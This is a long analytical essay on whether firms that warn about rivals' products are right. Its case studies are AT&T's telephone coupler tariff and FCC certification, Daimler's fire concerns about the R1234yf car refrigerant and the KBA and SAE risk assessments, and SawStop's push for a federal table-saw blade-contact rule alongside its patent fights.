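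Excessive signal power mainly endangered other people's calls. Long-distance systems combined hundreds or thousands of conversations and amplified them together. A stronger signal is easier to hear above an amplifier's constant hiss, but strong signals also mix inside the amplifier and create noise in other conversations. The panel reported that the best compromise was a long-term average of about 0.025 milliwatts (thousandths of a watt) per channel. Each user's limit could be twice that, because not all channels were busy at once and people don't usually talk in both directions at the same time. Adjusted for the usual loss between two points in the network, the limit became 0.063 milliwatts at the customer's local exchange, averaged over any three seconds.

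AT&T's tariff already contained this limit on signal strength, and the panel judged it technically sound. The panel also found that the network had no filters or limiters to correct a signal that was too strong. People talking had no reason to exceed the limit, but people sending computer data did, because a stronger signal reduced their own errors, though it worsened everyone else's service.

A signal at the wrong frequency could cause as much trouble as one that was too powerful. Long-distance exchanges used a tone of 2,600 hertz to control calls, so a device that produced a similar tone could cut off a call or cause a billing error. The tariff therefore required any signal near that frequency to be no stronger than the signal the device was sending at lower frequencies. The exchange's receivers were built not to respond to a tone accompanied by that much other sound.

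Electrical balance keeps conversations private. The two wires in a telephone line are closely matched, so most of the interference between neighbouring lines cancels out. If one wire touches the earth, the leakage between lines can increase a hundredfold, or as much as a millionfold if the same fault occurs on two lines. Poor design or a staple through the insulation can cause this. The fourth fault was bad control signals. A poorly made dial could send pulses that the exchange misread, so customers reached wrong numbers and were charged for the calls.

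So AT&T was right that outside equipment could be dangerous. But each of the four faults concerns what reaches the telephone line, regardless of who made the equipment. A Western Electric telephone that put 110 volts on the line would have endangered a repairman as much as a competitor's telephone that did the same.

The panel accepted two ways of protecting the network. One was AT&T's couplers, although it found some of them complicated and only marginally effective. The other was certification under federal authority, with equipment tests, licensed technicians and regular inspections. The panel rejected self-certification by manufacturers or users because it wanted the decision made by people without a financial stake in the equipment. AT&T had just as much at stake, but its own tariff lacked this kind of safeguard, as did ASME's process when it let a competitor help judge Hydrolevel's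 device.

### Limits that any manufacturer could meet

The FCC took five more years to adopt certification. An advisory committee that included AT&T worked on standards for PBXs from 1971, and in 1972 the FCC convened a joint board of federal and state regulators. In September 1973 AT&T's chairman, John deButts, publicly opposed certification, warning that dividing responsibility for the network could damage it, perhaps irreversibly.

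The next month, AT&T told the FCC that long-distance lines leased for private use had at least 50% more trouble reports when the customer had supplied a terminal, and that ordinary lines had over 25% more. These figures are weak evidence of danger to the network. A trouble report might concern the customer's own reception, or even a defective coupler, and customers who bought special equipment may have used their lines differently. AT&T officials later conceded that the studies didn't "prove anything".

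A more useful AT&T figure was that 8.5% of customers who supplied their own data equipment on some private lines exceeded the limits on signal power. This fits the Academy's warning about data users, and AT&T said the excess power degraded other customers' service. But AT&T could detect the excess only by measuring against a limit, and the same measurement could have identified the equipment that needed fixing.

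Some AT&T staff had lost confidence in the argument. A report apparently written in 1971 by one of the company's representatives on the PBX committee described a "credibility gap", because telephone companies found it virtually impossible to cite cases of harm. A 1972 report to management recommended dropping the coupler requirement. However, several state utility commissions and the joint board supported couplers, as AT&T did.

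In November 1975 the FCC found the coupler tariff unnecessarily restrictive and adopted its certification rules, which became Part 68 of its regulations. A manufacturer could register a product by showing that it met technical limits covering the four hazards the Academy had identified, and customers could then connect it without renting AT&T's coupler. The FCC extended the rules in 1976 to PBXs that contained protective circuits, and in April 1978 it dropped the protective-circuit requirement for properly registered and installed systems.

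Under the 1997 version of the FCC's *Hazardous voltage limitations*, registered equipment must not put more than 70 volts peak on the telephone connection for more than one second, apart from the voltages used for signalling. This limit applies even after any conceivable failure in handling, operation or repair. Household current at 110 volts peaks at about 156 volts, so any manufacturer's telephone that let it reach the line would exceed twice the permitted voltage. The limits don't cover sound quality or reliability, which customers can judge for themselves.

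### What happened to the feared harm

When the FCC adopted registration, it noted that various users had long connected competitors' equipment without couplers and that nobody had demonstrated harm to the network. In 1983, five years after the requirement for protective circuits ended, Oakes wrote that nobody had yet proved such harm before the FCC or in Litton's lawsuit. AT&T had a strong reason to find an example of harm, because the jury had awarded Litton $92 million, which antitrust law tripled to about $277 million.

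The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith, and Oakes's court upheld the verdict. AT&T blamed Litton's failure on weak products and a bribery scandal. It also argued that it had only been stating its case to a regulator, the defence that had protected the railroads in *Noerr*. The court held that that defence didn't protect AT&T from Litton's claim as a competitor.

In the federal government's separate antitrust case, *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (1981), Judge Greene found evidence that AT&T had resisted certification because it worried about its revenues and market position. He thought inferior equipment might cause some harm, but saw no proof that the danger was serious enough to justify the couplers. AT&T had not completed its defence at that point, and the parties settled before a final judgment.

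The evidence against the couplers is stronger than the evidence on how safe registered telephones were. Most of it comes from the years before registration, and some harm is hard to trace. The Academy warned that leakage between lines could continue for a long time without the responsible customer noticing. If registered telephones caused little trouble, the limits may also be part of the reason. AT&T's safety argument therefore justified testing equipment, but not charging every competitor's customer for a coupler.

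### When a test can't replace a ban

The FCC could replace a rule about who made telephones with a test of their effects on the network, because a telephone could affect the network only through one connection. An inspector could measure the voltage and signals there without understanding the rest of the device. Engineers also knew how the network would respond, so they could account for AT&T's warning that small faults in many telephones could add up. They could calculate the total signal the amplifiers could handle and divide it among the users.

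A regulator can't write such a test if nobody knows which property of a product causes the harm, or how much of it is too much. A test is also not enough if the danger depends mostly on what people do with the product afterwards. The Academy faced a mild version of this problem, so it wanted licensed installers and inspections. Measurement also can't settle what counts as harm. Both sides in the Hush-A-Phone case could accept the figure of 13 decibels and still disagree about whether customers were entitled to make their own speech less clear.

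The hardest failures to regulate are those that are very rare but irreversible. The telephone company could disconnect a faulty PBX, and engineers could tighten a limit that proved too loose. If the first serious failure would be a disaster, regulators can't learn from failures this way and may have to restrict who can make or operate the product. They will then probably rely on the record and expertise of established firms, which gives those firms the advantage that AT&T lost in 1975.

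## Was Daimler right about the fire risk of a new car refrigerant?

In September 2012 Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, announced that R1234yf, the refrigerant its industry had chosen for car air conditioning, could catch fire when it leaked onto a hot engine. Daimler was right that it could, but the evidence suggests that such fires would be rare. The danger was hard to test because it would appear only if several unlikely things happened in the same crash. Much of the dispute was about whether to judge R1234yf by the worst plausible crash or by how often people would be hurt.

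### Why carmakers needed a new refrigerant

A car's air conditioner circulates a fluid that absorbs heat from the cabin and releases it near the front of the car. Some of the fluid leaks out. For years the standard fluid was R134a, a powerful greenhouse gas. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2024), estimates that the country's cars leaked 2,400 tonnes of it in 2013, which had the same warming effect as 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

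A 2006 European Union law, quoted in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (2018), banned refrigerants with a global warming potential above 150 in newly approved types of car from January 2011 and in all new cars from January 2017. Global warming potential is the warming a gas causes compared with the same weight of carbon dioxide. R1234yf has a potential of 4, according to WardsAuto's *Mercedes air conditioning technology goes green*. R134a's is more than 350 times higher, or about 1,400, according to *Auto Engineering Panel Backs Climate-Friendly Coolant* by the American environmental group NRDC.

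Carbon dioxide also works as a refrigerant. It can't burn, and its global warming potential is 1 by definition. But dsf.my's *Mercedes-Benz to use carbon dioxide in their air conditioning systems* (2015) explains that carbon dioxide systems run at more than 100 bar, about ten times the usual pressure, so manufacturers have to redesign the hoses, seals and other parts.

The law left the choice of refrigerant to carmakers, who settled on R1234yf in 2009. Deliveries ran late, and the European Commission let all carmakers keep using R134a until the end of 2012, according to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt's *Report on flammability and HF exposure trials with vehicle air conditioning systems* (2013). The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's motor transport authority, later ran the most important tests in the dispute.

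### Who stood to gain

Honeywell and its partner DuPont had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in R1234yf, and Honeywell alone had secured more than 100 patents on it, according to CHEManager's *Coolant Safety Row Puts the Heat on Europe's Carmakers* (2012). Each car needed about $70 worth of the refrigerant, and Europe bought roughly 14 million air-conditioned cars a year, so the two companies could hope for sales of almost $1 billion a year once the law had removed R134a from the market. Arkema, a French chemical company, had already prompted an EU antitrust investigation of Honeywell.

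Honeywell and DuPont accused Daimler of staging its test to cause a scare. Honeywell's managers pointed out that Daimler was trying to cut costs by a billion euros and that R1234yf cost ten times as much as R134a. They also suspected that Daimler was testing the EU's resolve before a fight over exhaust emissions. Daimler denied having an ulterior motive and said that giving up R1234yf would raise its costs.

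The saving on refrigerant looks too small to explain so much trouble. If filling a car with R134a cost $7 instead of $70, Daimler saved $63 a car. It eventually sold 133,713 cars with R134a in breach of the law, according to the Australian trade association VASA in *Slapped wrist, but no fine for Germany over HFCs* (2018). That would have saved about $8.4 million, less than 1% of Daimler's target.

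Daimler's change of mind was more suspicious. On September 17, 2012, the German carmakers' association gave a presentation, co-authored by Daimler, concluding that cars with R1234yf were as safe as those with R134a. DuPont quoted it in a statement that appears in Vehicle Service Pros' *DuPont Flurochemicals affirms confidence that HFO-1234yf refrigerant safe for use in vehicles*. Daimler announced the opposite eight days later, although its engineers had seen the first fire in early August. Either the people who wrote the presentation didn't know about the fire or Daimler let them go ahead while it checked the result. But a company planning a scare would have had little reason to endorse the product a week beforehand.

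Daimler later began developing carbon dioxide as its preferred replacement, which gave it a competitive interest in that refrigerant. Volkswagen's chairman, Ferdinand Piëch, also backed carbon dioxide in November 2012 because it was "guaranteed not to burn". If R1234yf failed, carmakers already working on carbon dioxide would have had a lead over the rest. This motive explains Daimler's persistence better than it explains the company's first warning, when Daimler asked only to keep using R134a.

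Environmental groups disagreed about what should replace R134a. Groups in Germany wanted carmakers to develop carbon dioxide systems, while NRDC supported R1234yf because it was ready to use and every month of delay meant more cars with R134a.

### How Daimler produced the fire

Daimler's engineers drove a Mercedes B-Class until it was hot, then opened a tiny hole in its refrigerant line. A fine spray of R1234yf refrigerant and compressor oil hit the turbocharged engine and caught fire. The burning refrigerant gave off hydrogen fluoride, a poisonous and corrosive gas that etched the windscreen milky white.

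Daimler's test represented a serious head-on collision that severs the refrigerant line, according to the company's statement in ACR News' *Daimler shuns new refrigerant R1234yf*. Daimler ran similar tests with R134a, which didn't ignite. This made its comparison better than the one in Harold Brown's experiments on calves, which never used direct current.

Reports differ on how often R1234yf burned in Daimler's tests. CHEManager reports fires in more than two-thirds of the simulated collisions, while Autoblog's *VW joins Daimler's protest of new A/C refrigerant as EU deadline* (2013) reports them in all 20 tests. Both figures describe the chance of a fire once refrigerant is spraying onto a very hot engine, which is much higher than the chance in an ordinary crash. Daimler also used undamaged cars, whereas a real collision can crush the space where refrigerant and air would mix, and steam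 from a broken radiator can prevent ignition.

Chris Seeton, a Honeywell engineer, said the test "was engineered for that outcome". A company that chooses its own test conditions can often find some that support its case. But others had warned of the danger before Daimler did. Obrist Engineering, a small Austrian firm, reported in February 2008 that R1234yf could burn at the temperatures of a running engine, and the KBA had been following similar warnings since 2009.

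Daimler also decided to recall the 1,300 cars it had already filled with R1234yf, including about 432 SL sports cars in the United States. Mercedes-Benz USA's *Replace Refrigerant R1234yf with Refrigerant R134a* (2012) instructed dealers to drain the refrigerant, fit new hoses and refill the system with R134a, and allowed them about two hours per car. The recall is some evidence that Daimler believed its own warning, though 1,300 short repairs cost little for a company of its size.

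### How the SAE panel estimated the risk

In October 2012 SAE International organised a panel of carmakers to examine Daimler's claim. The panel used a fault tree, a diagram of everything that must go wrong before a harmful event happens. Engineers estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities.

Thomas Lewandowski explained the panel's fault tree in *Clarifications to Questions Raised at 2nd Stakeholders Meeting on Fault Tree Analysis* (2014). In this tree, a car has to crash and its air conditioner has to leak. Enough refrigerant must then reach a surface at 700°C or more, and neither steam nor the cooling fan can prevent ignition. The flames have to spread, and someone has to be unable to get out of the car.

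The panel gave its results per vehicle operating hour, and the last column of the table converts them into yearly numbers for 100 million cars that each run 300 hours a year. The column gives only a sense of scale, because Lewandowski warned against using the estimates to predict actual numbers of fires. The panel's cautious assumptions would make those predictions too high.

| Event | Rate per operating hour | Yearly number in 100 million cars |
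|---|---|---|
| Vehicle fire from any cause | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 30,000 |
| Vehicle fire related to R1234yf | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 15 |
| Injury or death from any vehicle fire | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 900 |
| Person exposed to an R1234yf fire | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.09 |

The panel publicised the smallest number. ACHR News' *SAE's Final R-1234yf Safety Research Says Risk Is Minimal* (2013) reports that SAE compared the exposure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹² with the rate of all vehicle fires and found a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude. Honeywell's press release, PR Newswire's *World's Leading Automotive Engineering Organization and Eleven Global Automakers*, gave the difference as "300,000 times". This comparison is misleading because it sets the rate at which people are exposed to one kind of fire against the rate at which cars burn for any reason, whether or not anyone is inside. Comparing fires with fires gives a ratio of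 2,000, and comparing harm to people with exposure of people gives 10,000. Both ratios are still very reassuring, so SAE did not need to use the misleading comparison.

The German carmakers had asked the panel to estimate how often fires would occur, but the panel preferred to estimate how often people would be exposed to them, because most people get out of a burning car before the fire hurts them. The panel changed its fault tree to estimate both, but Daimler, BMW and Audi left before the work was finished. BMW told Reuters that it didn't want to call the results wrong but wasn't convinced that the methods could guarantee its safety standards.

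NRDC's *Society of Automotive Engineers' Final Report Backs Climate-Friendly Coolant* says that Volkswagen left too, and that the four dropped out because the conclusions were unfavorable to them. Ten companies, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota, stayed and endorsed the report. They also had a stake in the outcome, since carmakers outside Germany had already put R1234yf in their first models and could have been forced to recall those cars if the refrigerant had been found dangerous.

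Daimler told a European Commission working group in December 2013 that the fault tree "unduly dilutes" the risk (Maratou, 2013, *MAC update*). Multiplying probabilities can understate a risk if the steps are related. Suppose one crash in 100 involves a very hot engine and one in 100 severs the refrigerant line. If the two are independent, they coincide in one crash in 10,000. But fast motorway driving makes both more likely. If half of the crashes with very hot engines also sever the line, the two coincide in one crash in 200, which is 50 times as often.

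Lewandowski answered that the panel had checked whether its multiplied results were plausible and had used separate probabilities for different kinds of crash. These measures reduce the problem of related steps but do not remove it. He also said that 84% of the panel's inputs came from accident statistics, experiments, models or design principles, and the rest from expert judgement. Even if the risk estimate for R1234yf fires were fifty times too low, such fires would be only a fortieth as common as the car fires that already happen.

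### Twenty-two leaks in four cars

The KBA ran its own tests in 2013 because the manufacturers contradicted each other and no impartial body had tested the cars. It chose a Subaru Impreza, an Opel Mokka, a Hyundai i30 and a Mercedes B180, and had them bought without telling the sellers why. TÜV Rheinland's *Investigations into the possible flammability of refrigerant R1234yf in motor vehicles* (2013) describes how the company tested them.

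TÜV Rheinland's drivers drove each car at its top speed until the engine temperatures stopped rising. They then crashed the cars into a barrier at 40 km/h, fast enough to damage the air conditioner but slow enough to leave air around the engine. The KBA estimated that about three in every 10,000 cars in Germany have a crash of this kind each year. Two of the four cars leaked refrigerant, but the Mercedes didn't.

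The testers repaired the cars just enough to drive them and heated them up again by towing a braked trailer. They aimed for 50°C below the maximum, to allow for cooling as a driver brakes before a crash. Then they parked the cars and released refrigerant at three levels of severity:

- Level 1 used only the leaks that the crash had made.
- Level 2 added holes in parts that the crash had damaged but not broken open.
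- Level 3 allowed for older hoses, faster crashes and hotter engines.

The ten tests at levels 1 and 2 produced no fires and less than one part per million (ppm) of hydrogen fluoride. Two of the twelve tests at level 3 produced fires, both in the Mercedes.

Both fires came from a leak that Daimler had suggested, for which the testers dented a high-pressure hose connection to make an oval opening facing the engine. They tested R1234yf with this leak alone three times and got two fires. In two other tests, the condenser at the front of the car also leaked, and nothing ignited. Daimler said that crash tests at higher energy produce this kind of opening, and a manufacturer should know how its own hoses break. But the fires in the official tests still depended partly on information from the company making the accusation.

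The testers also tested R134a once with the same leak, and it didn't ignite. That one test proves little, because R1234yf also didn't ignite in one of its three tests. Daimler's earlier tests strengthen the evidence for a difference between the two refrigerants.

Hydrogen fluoride in the engine compartment briefly exceeded 3,000 ppm in one fire and 5,000 ppm in the other. A common guideline limit for avoiding lasting harm is 95 ppm over ten minutes. The testers found no hydrogen fluoride inside the car, but they could measure there for only about 30 seconds after the leak began.

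Lewandowski argued that these results validated the SAE panel's estimate. The results are consistent with that estimate, but ten tests are too few to confirm that an event is rare. If one leak in ten caused a fire, ten tests would still have a 35% chance of producing no fires.

The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt concluded that test levels 1 and 2 didn't provide enough evidence of a serious risk to justify immediate action. It also concluded that R1234yf tended to make cars less safe than R134a did, and strongly recommended more research. Daimler and Honeywell could therefore each quote the report in support of their own position.

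### Not enough evidence, or none?

The European Commission asked scientists at its Joint Research Centre to review the KBA's work. In *JRC technical and scientific support to the research on safety aspects* (2014), they agreed with the KBA about levels 1 and 2 but went further, saying that those tests provided no evidence of a serious risk. They dismissed level 3 because EU law defines a safe product by its "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use".

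The Joint Research Centre (JRC) had figures to support this. Driving above 180 km/h accounts for about 0.01% of the distance Europeans travel by car. Of 4,400 vehicles searched in a German accident database, 27, or 0.6%, had the combination of front and side damage that the Mercedes test assumed. The search didn't check whether a refrigerant line ran through the damaged area. A fire like the one in the test would also have needed a very hot engine and the right kind of hole, so it must be much rarer than the damage.

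But the JRC accepted that a driver could also overheat an engine by towing a caravan uphill or accelerating hard in town, and nobody had estimated how often that coincides with a crash. The JRC said the combined probability of the level 3 conditions "was not determined", then assumed it was far lower than for levels 1 and 2. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the fires would be ten or ten thousand times rarer.

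The law also made the JRC's question narrower than Daimler's. Under EU product safety rules, a product isn't dangerous just because a safer one exists, so the JRC declined to compare R1234yf with R134a. Its finding of no evidence of a serious risk therefore didn't contradict the KBA's view that the new refrigerant was worse than the old one.

The Umweltbundesamt's *European JRC report on R1234yf ignores fire incidents* (2014) objected that the JRC's review included no tests of its own and left out fires that Daimler, the carmakers' association and a government laboratory had produced. The agency had advised the KBA on its tests and sold neither cars nor refrigerants. It added that the KBA had meant levels 1 and 2 to represent a probable accident, so they couldn't show what would happen in the worst accident. The JRC also hadn't answered the KBA's questions about fires in tunnels and garages.

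These are good objections to treating the review as a complete safety assessment, as Honeywell did. Honeywell called it the "final word", according to just-auto, while Mercedes said its position was unchanged. But the Umweltbundesamt did not estimate how often a fire would start in any of the additional ways it listed.

### How both sides could have sound data

The measured temperature at which R1234yf ignites depends on the kind of hot metal, the movement of the air and how long the gas stays in contact with the surface. Holtappels (2014), of Germany's federal materials institute BAM, collected published values ranging from 405°C, in Honeywell's own safety data sheet, to 750°C, in an earlier SAE assessment. BAM had measured 525°C and 600°C, Daimler reported 635°C, and the later SAE panel used 700°C.

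The fires in the KBA's tests started when the hottest sensor read 694°C and 705°C, close to the SAE panel's figure. But twelve other tests between 696°C and 770°C produced no fire, so a single threshold is a simplification. The JRC also pointed out that nobody could prove the sensors had been at the hottest spots.

The disagreement over frequency is easier to resolve. Daimler was mainly measuring the chance that R1234yf ignites once it sprays onto a very hot engine, while the SAE panel was estimating how often a crash leads to such a fire. Suppose one crash in 10,000 causes such a spray and two-thirds of those sprays ignite. An engineer who simulates the spray will see a fire in most tests, while a statistician who counts crashes will find one fire in 15,000.

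The statistician's number, together with how badly each fire would hurt people, is the better guide for deciding whether to allow R1234yf in millions of cars. Every alternative also has drawbacks, so a rule against any increase in any risk would have excluded every option. Lewandowski noted that carbon dioxide is more toxic than R134a and cools less well, though Mercedes disputed the second point, and R134a does more damage to the climate.

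Daimler's test was more useful for designing a car. It showed where a spray could ignite, so engineers could move a refrigerant line or shield a hot surface. NRDC reported that other carmakers and the refrigerant makers were privately baffled that Daimler hadn't done this.

### From a boycott to argon

Daimler instead kept selling new models with R134a. In May 2013 the German authorities let it use a vehicle approval that predated the refrigerant limit for some of them. The Commission announced in December 2015 that it would take Germany to court. It claimed that no other carmaker shared Daimler's concerns and that the KBA had rejected them, according to VASA's *EC takes Germany to court for letting Benz use banned R134a* (2015). This was an exaggeration, since Volkswagen had supported Daimler and the KBA had asked for more research.

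In October 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled on three complaints about vehicle approvals and penalties. VASA reports that the court found Germany had failed to act in time, taking almost four years to order a recall. Germany had to pay its own costs and half of the Commission's, but no fine. The Commission later sent Germany a formal notice for failing to act on the judgment, according to Cooling Post's *EC urges Germany to comply with MAC directive judgement*.

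By then Daimler had changed its position. In December 2013 it had argued that shields, insulation and steam from the coolant weren't fully effective against fire. In October 2015 it agreed to use R1234yf with its own safety system, described in IIR's *Daimler agrees to use R1234yf to comply with EU regulations*. In a severe frontal crash, a generator releases argon, which doesn't burn, around the hottest parts of the engine. The argon cools them and keeps the refrigerant away. Daimler had applied for a patent on the system and fitted it to petrol cars.

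Daimler called R1234yf an interim solution and planned to introduce carbon dioxide systems in its S-Class and E-Class from 2017. Few other carmakers followed. By 2024, almost all new passenger cars sold in the EU used R1234yf, according to the industry page *Mobile Air Conditioning*. Daimler's warning delayed its own adoption of R1234yf but did not stop the refrigerant from becoming the standard.

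Nobody appears to have published a count of the fires that R1234yf has caused on the road. In 2024 the Umweltbundesamt still cited laboratory and car tests as evidence that the refrigerant could burn. Its widespread use makes a very high risk unlikely, however. At the KBA's estimated rate, 100 million cars would have about 29,000 crashes a year of the kind it simulated. If two-thirds of them caused refrigerant fires, as in Daimler's simulations, that would add about 19,000 fires a year to the usual 30,000, which would be hard to miss. But 15 extra fires a year, as the SAE panel estimated, or even 150, could easily go unnoticed unless investigators routinely recorded which fluid had ignited first.

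## Can a company be right about a danger and profit from the remedy?

Car fires from R1234yf may be too rare to count, but American emergency departments treat about 70 people a day for injuries from table saw blades. A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass invented a device that stops the blade when it touches skin. He and his colleagues founded a company, SawStop, and in 2003 they asked the US government to require this kind of protection on every table saw. With such a rule, SawStop could sell its saws to people who would otherwise have bought cheaper ones, and charge competitors for using its patents.

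### A blade that stops within milliseconds

SawStop's saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. The human body can store electric charge, so a finger that touches the blade changes the signal, while dry wood barely affects it. When the signal changes, the saw drives a brake into the blade to stop it, and the blade's momentum pulls it below the table. Aluminium and very wet wood can also set off the brake, so the user can turn the system off before cutting them.

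The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that regulates household products, tested the device by pushing an artificial finger into a spinning blade at one metre per second. The CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) reports cuts of 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres in eleven tests. At that speed a finger travels one millimetre per millisecond, so the blade must have stopped or dropped within about three milliseconds.

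The CPSC proposed limiting the depth of the cut to 3.5 millimetres. UL, a product-testing company, had put the boundary between simple and complicated finger wounds at 4 millimetres below the surface of the skin. The CPSC subtracted half a millimetre because its artificial finger had no outer layer of skin.

In 2012 SawStop estimated that the system added about $58 to the cost of a saw, and another firm estimated $74. Manufacturers would also have to redesign their saws and strengthen the lightest ones. The CPSC expected this to add between $193 and $651 to the price of a bench saw, the small portable type that makes up about four-fifths of sales. The low figure came from SawStop and the high one from the Power Tool Institute (PTI), the trade association of SawStop's competitors, so both came from parties with a stake in the outcome. The cheapest saws cost less than $150, and the CPSC thought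 their price would rise to $400 or more. Each time the brake fires, the owner also needs a new $95 cartridge and usually a new blade.

### How the CPSC valued a finger

The CPSC estimated that table saw blades sent 26,500 people to emergency departments in 2017, including 2,800 with amputations. It counted cases at a sample of hospitals and scaled them up to the whole country. It used a statistical model to estimate that another 22,675 people went to doctors' offices or elsewhere, for a total of 49,176. At this rate, ten years of use would produce about one injury for every 18 bench saws.

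The CPSC put the cost of these injuries at $3.97 billion a year, or about $80,650 each. Medical bills and lost work made up 31% of this. The other 69% was pain and suffering, which the agency estimated from jury awards. Amputations were about 9% of the injuries but 55% of the cost.

The total came to $411 a year for each bench saw in use, or $3,503 over a ten-year life with future injuries discounted by 3% a year. The CPSC assumed that the device would prevent 90% of this, and compared the savings with the cost of making the saw and replacing its parts, plus the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw at the higher price.

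| Type of saw | Injury costs prevented per saw | Cost per saw | Net benefit per saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | $3,153 | $338 to $1,210 | $1,943 to $2,815 |
| Contractor (heavier, for workshops) | $5,175 | $531 to $1,376 | $3,799 to $4,644 |
| Cabinet (heaviest) | $11,579 | $576 to $1,276 | $10,303 to $11,003 |

Multiplying these figures by expected sales gives a net benefit of about $1.1 to $2.1 billion a year. The CPSC published a higher range, $1.28 to $2.32 billion, because its last step mistakenly used the full injury costs instead of 90% of them, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

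The value placed on pain and suffering matters more. Without it, and if bench saws have the same mix of costs as other saws, the device would prevent about $980 of injury costs per bench saw. That is well above SawStop's estimate of the device's cost but below PTI's, so medical bills and lost work are enough to justify the device on a cheap saw if SawStop is right about the price, but not if PTI is.

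### What the critics disputed

PTI argued that new saws were already much safer. Since 2010 the industry's voluntary standard has required an improved removable guard and a riving knife, a metal plate behind the blade that helps keep it from throwing the wood back at the user (kickback). The CPSC's own study of 2017 injuries supports PTI. It found that injuries were about seven times as likely on saws that didn't meet the standard.

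But the CPSC also estimated 30,100 emergency visits in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, although saws with the new guards had become the majority by then. Each figure could be wrong by about 6,000 in either direction. An error that size could hide a small improvement but hardly a sevenfold one, unless people were also using their saws much more. The new guards may have made little difference because users remove them. In the 2017 study, 22 of the 25 injured people whose saws had the new guard weren't using it.

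This dispute could change the result for cheap saws, because the CPSC based its estimate of benefits on the average saw in use, which may be more dangerous than a new one. If a new saw causes only a quarter as many injuries as the average, the device would prevent about $790 of injury costs per bench saw, which is between the low and high estimates of its cost. The CPSC accepted that costs might slightly exceed benefits if the guards worked as well as its 2017 study suggested.

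Critics also doubted that the device would prevent 90% of injury costs, since a hand that kickback pulls into the blade may be moving faster than one metre per second. The CPSC's tests confirmed that faster contact produced deeper cuts. In response to the critics, the agency cited SawStop, which reported no severe injuries in more than 7,000 activations and estimated that hands rarely approach the blade at more than 0.37 metres per second. PTI's accident reports are better evidence on this point, because PTI opposed the rule but found kickback in only 17% of accidents.

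Many woodworkers wanted the device to stay optional. Only about 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal favoured regulation, and some of the opponents owned SawStop saws. Their argument is stronger for table saws, which are often used by the person who bought them, than for New York's overhead wires, which killed people who had no say. A mandate could also push people towards other dangerous tools. The CPSC expected sales to fall by between 17% and 50%, but it didn't estimate how many people would use a circular saw or an old table saw instead.

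These objections leave the size of the benefit uncertain, especially for cheap saws. But the injuries are common and severe, and the device works. The main evidence for both claims comes from hospitals and CPSC tests, so it doesn't depend on trusting SawStop.

### Why other manufacturers didn't sell it

The CPSC received Gass's petition on April 15, 2003, but didn't formally begin work on a rule until October 2011. It proposed the 3.5-millimetre limit on May 12, 2017. UL had put similar requirements for its voluntary standard to a vote in 2015 and 2016, with support from the CPSC's staff, but both proposals failed.

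SawStop has sold saws with the device since 2004, but the large manufacturers didn't license it, and the two sides disagree about why. In a statement attached to the CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), Commissioner Richard Trumka suggested that manufacturers feared lawsuits. If a company sold one model with the device, people injured on its other models could argue that it had known how to protect them. Manufacturers had some reason to worry, since a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a man injured on a saw without such a device in *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011). Such lawsuits also helped SawStop by making its competitors' saws more expensive to sell.

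SawStop also sued its competitors, accusing them of jointly boycotting its technology. A federal judge dismissed the complaint on June 27, 2014 (Howsare, Kim and Samuels, *SawStop Stopped*, 2014), but an appeals court revived part of it the next year.

*Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) reports that other companies told the CPSC it was SawStop that had refused to license. Both accounts could be true of different years. A company has good reason to license its invention while it makes no saws of its own, but may prefer to keep the invention to itself once it is an established saw maker.

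By 2019, SawStop's owner was reluctant to negotiate licences. The German company TTS had bought SawStop in 2017, and when the CPSC asked about licences, its American chief executive replied that working out terms would be futile until a rule looked likely. He added that TTS would discuss wider adoption "while not unduly harming SawStop's interests". A company has little reason to negotiate over a rule that may never exist, but the CPSC needed the price of a licence to predict the rule's effects. Commissioner Peter Feldman (2023), in *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*, took the reply as a sign that the firm would exploit a monopoly.

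### The rival saw that SawStop removed

Bosch, one of the largest toolmakers, developed a competing system. Its Reaxx saw used sensing similar to SawStop's but fired a small gas cartridge that pushed the blade below the table (Hackaday, 2017). The blade survived, and one $100 cartridge lasted for two activations. In the CPSC's tests, the Reaxx cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres into an artificial finger, so it protected the user about as well as SawStop's system.

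In July 2015 SawStop complained about Bosch's Reaxx saw to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. The commission opened its investigation on September 1. Bosch replied that the saw used patented technology its own engineers had developed with PTI, according to Fine Homebuilding's *Bosch Responds to SawStop Lawsuit* (2016). On January 27, 2017, the commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and banned it from importing and selling the saw. The companies settled in August 2018 on secret terms, but Feldman found that Bosch hadn't brought the technology back to the American market.

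SawStop had a legal right to enforce its patents, and it had taken the risk of developing the device when larger firms hadn't. But it was asking the government to require this kind of protection while using its patents to force out a Bosch saw that provided it. The order against Bosch came less than four months before the CPSC proposed its 2017 rule. SawStop may well have wanted to prevent amputations, but it also wanted to make money from its saws.

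### A performance standard that one firm could meet

The CPSC proposed a performance standard that limited the depth of cut, rather than a specification standard. A performance standard normally does less to favour one firm, but if one firm's patents cover every affordable way of meeting the limit, it favours that firm almost as much. In 2023 the CPSC knew of only one other system on sale in the United States, made by the Austrian company Felder and sold on a saw that cost more than $25,000.

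On October 18, 2023, the commissioners approved a revised proposal by three votes to one. Feldman dissented because the CPSC didn't know which patents a manufacturer would need or on what terms it could license them. SawStop's founder had obtained more than 100 patents. In its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, warned that the costs would force most, and perhaps all, small table saw manufacturers out of the market. The office had raised the same concern about the 2017 proposal. The CPSC had answered in its 2023 proposal that the rule would encourage new inventions and that manufacturers would have three years to prepare.

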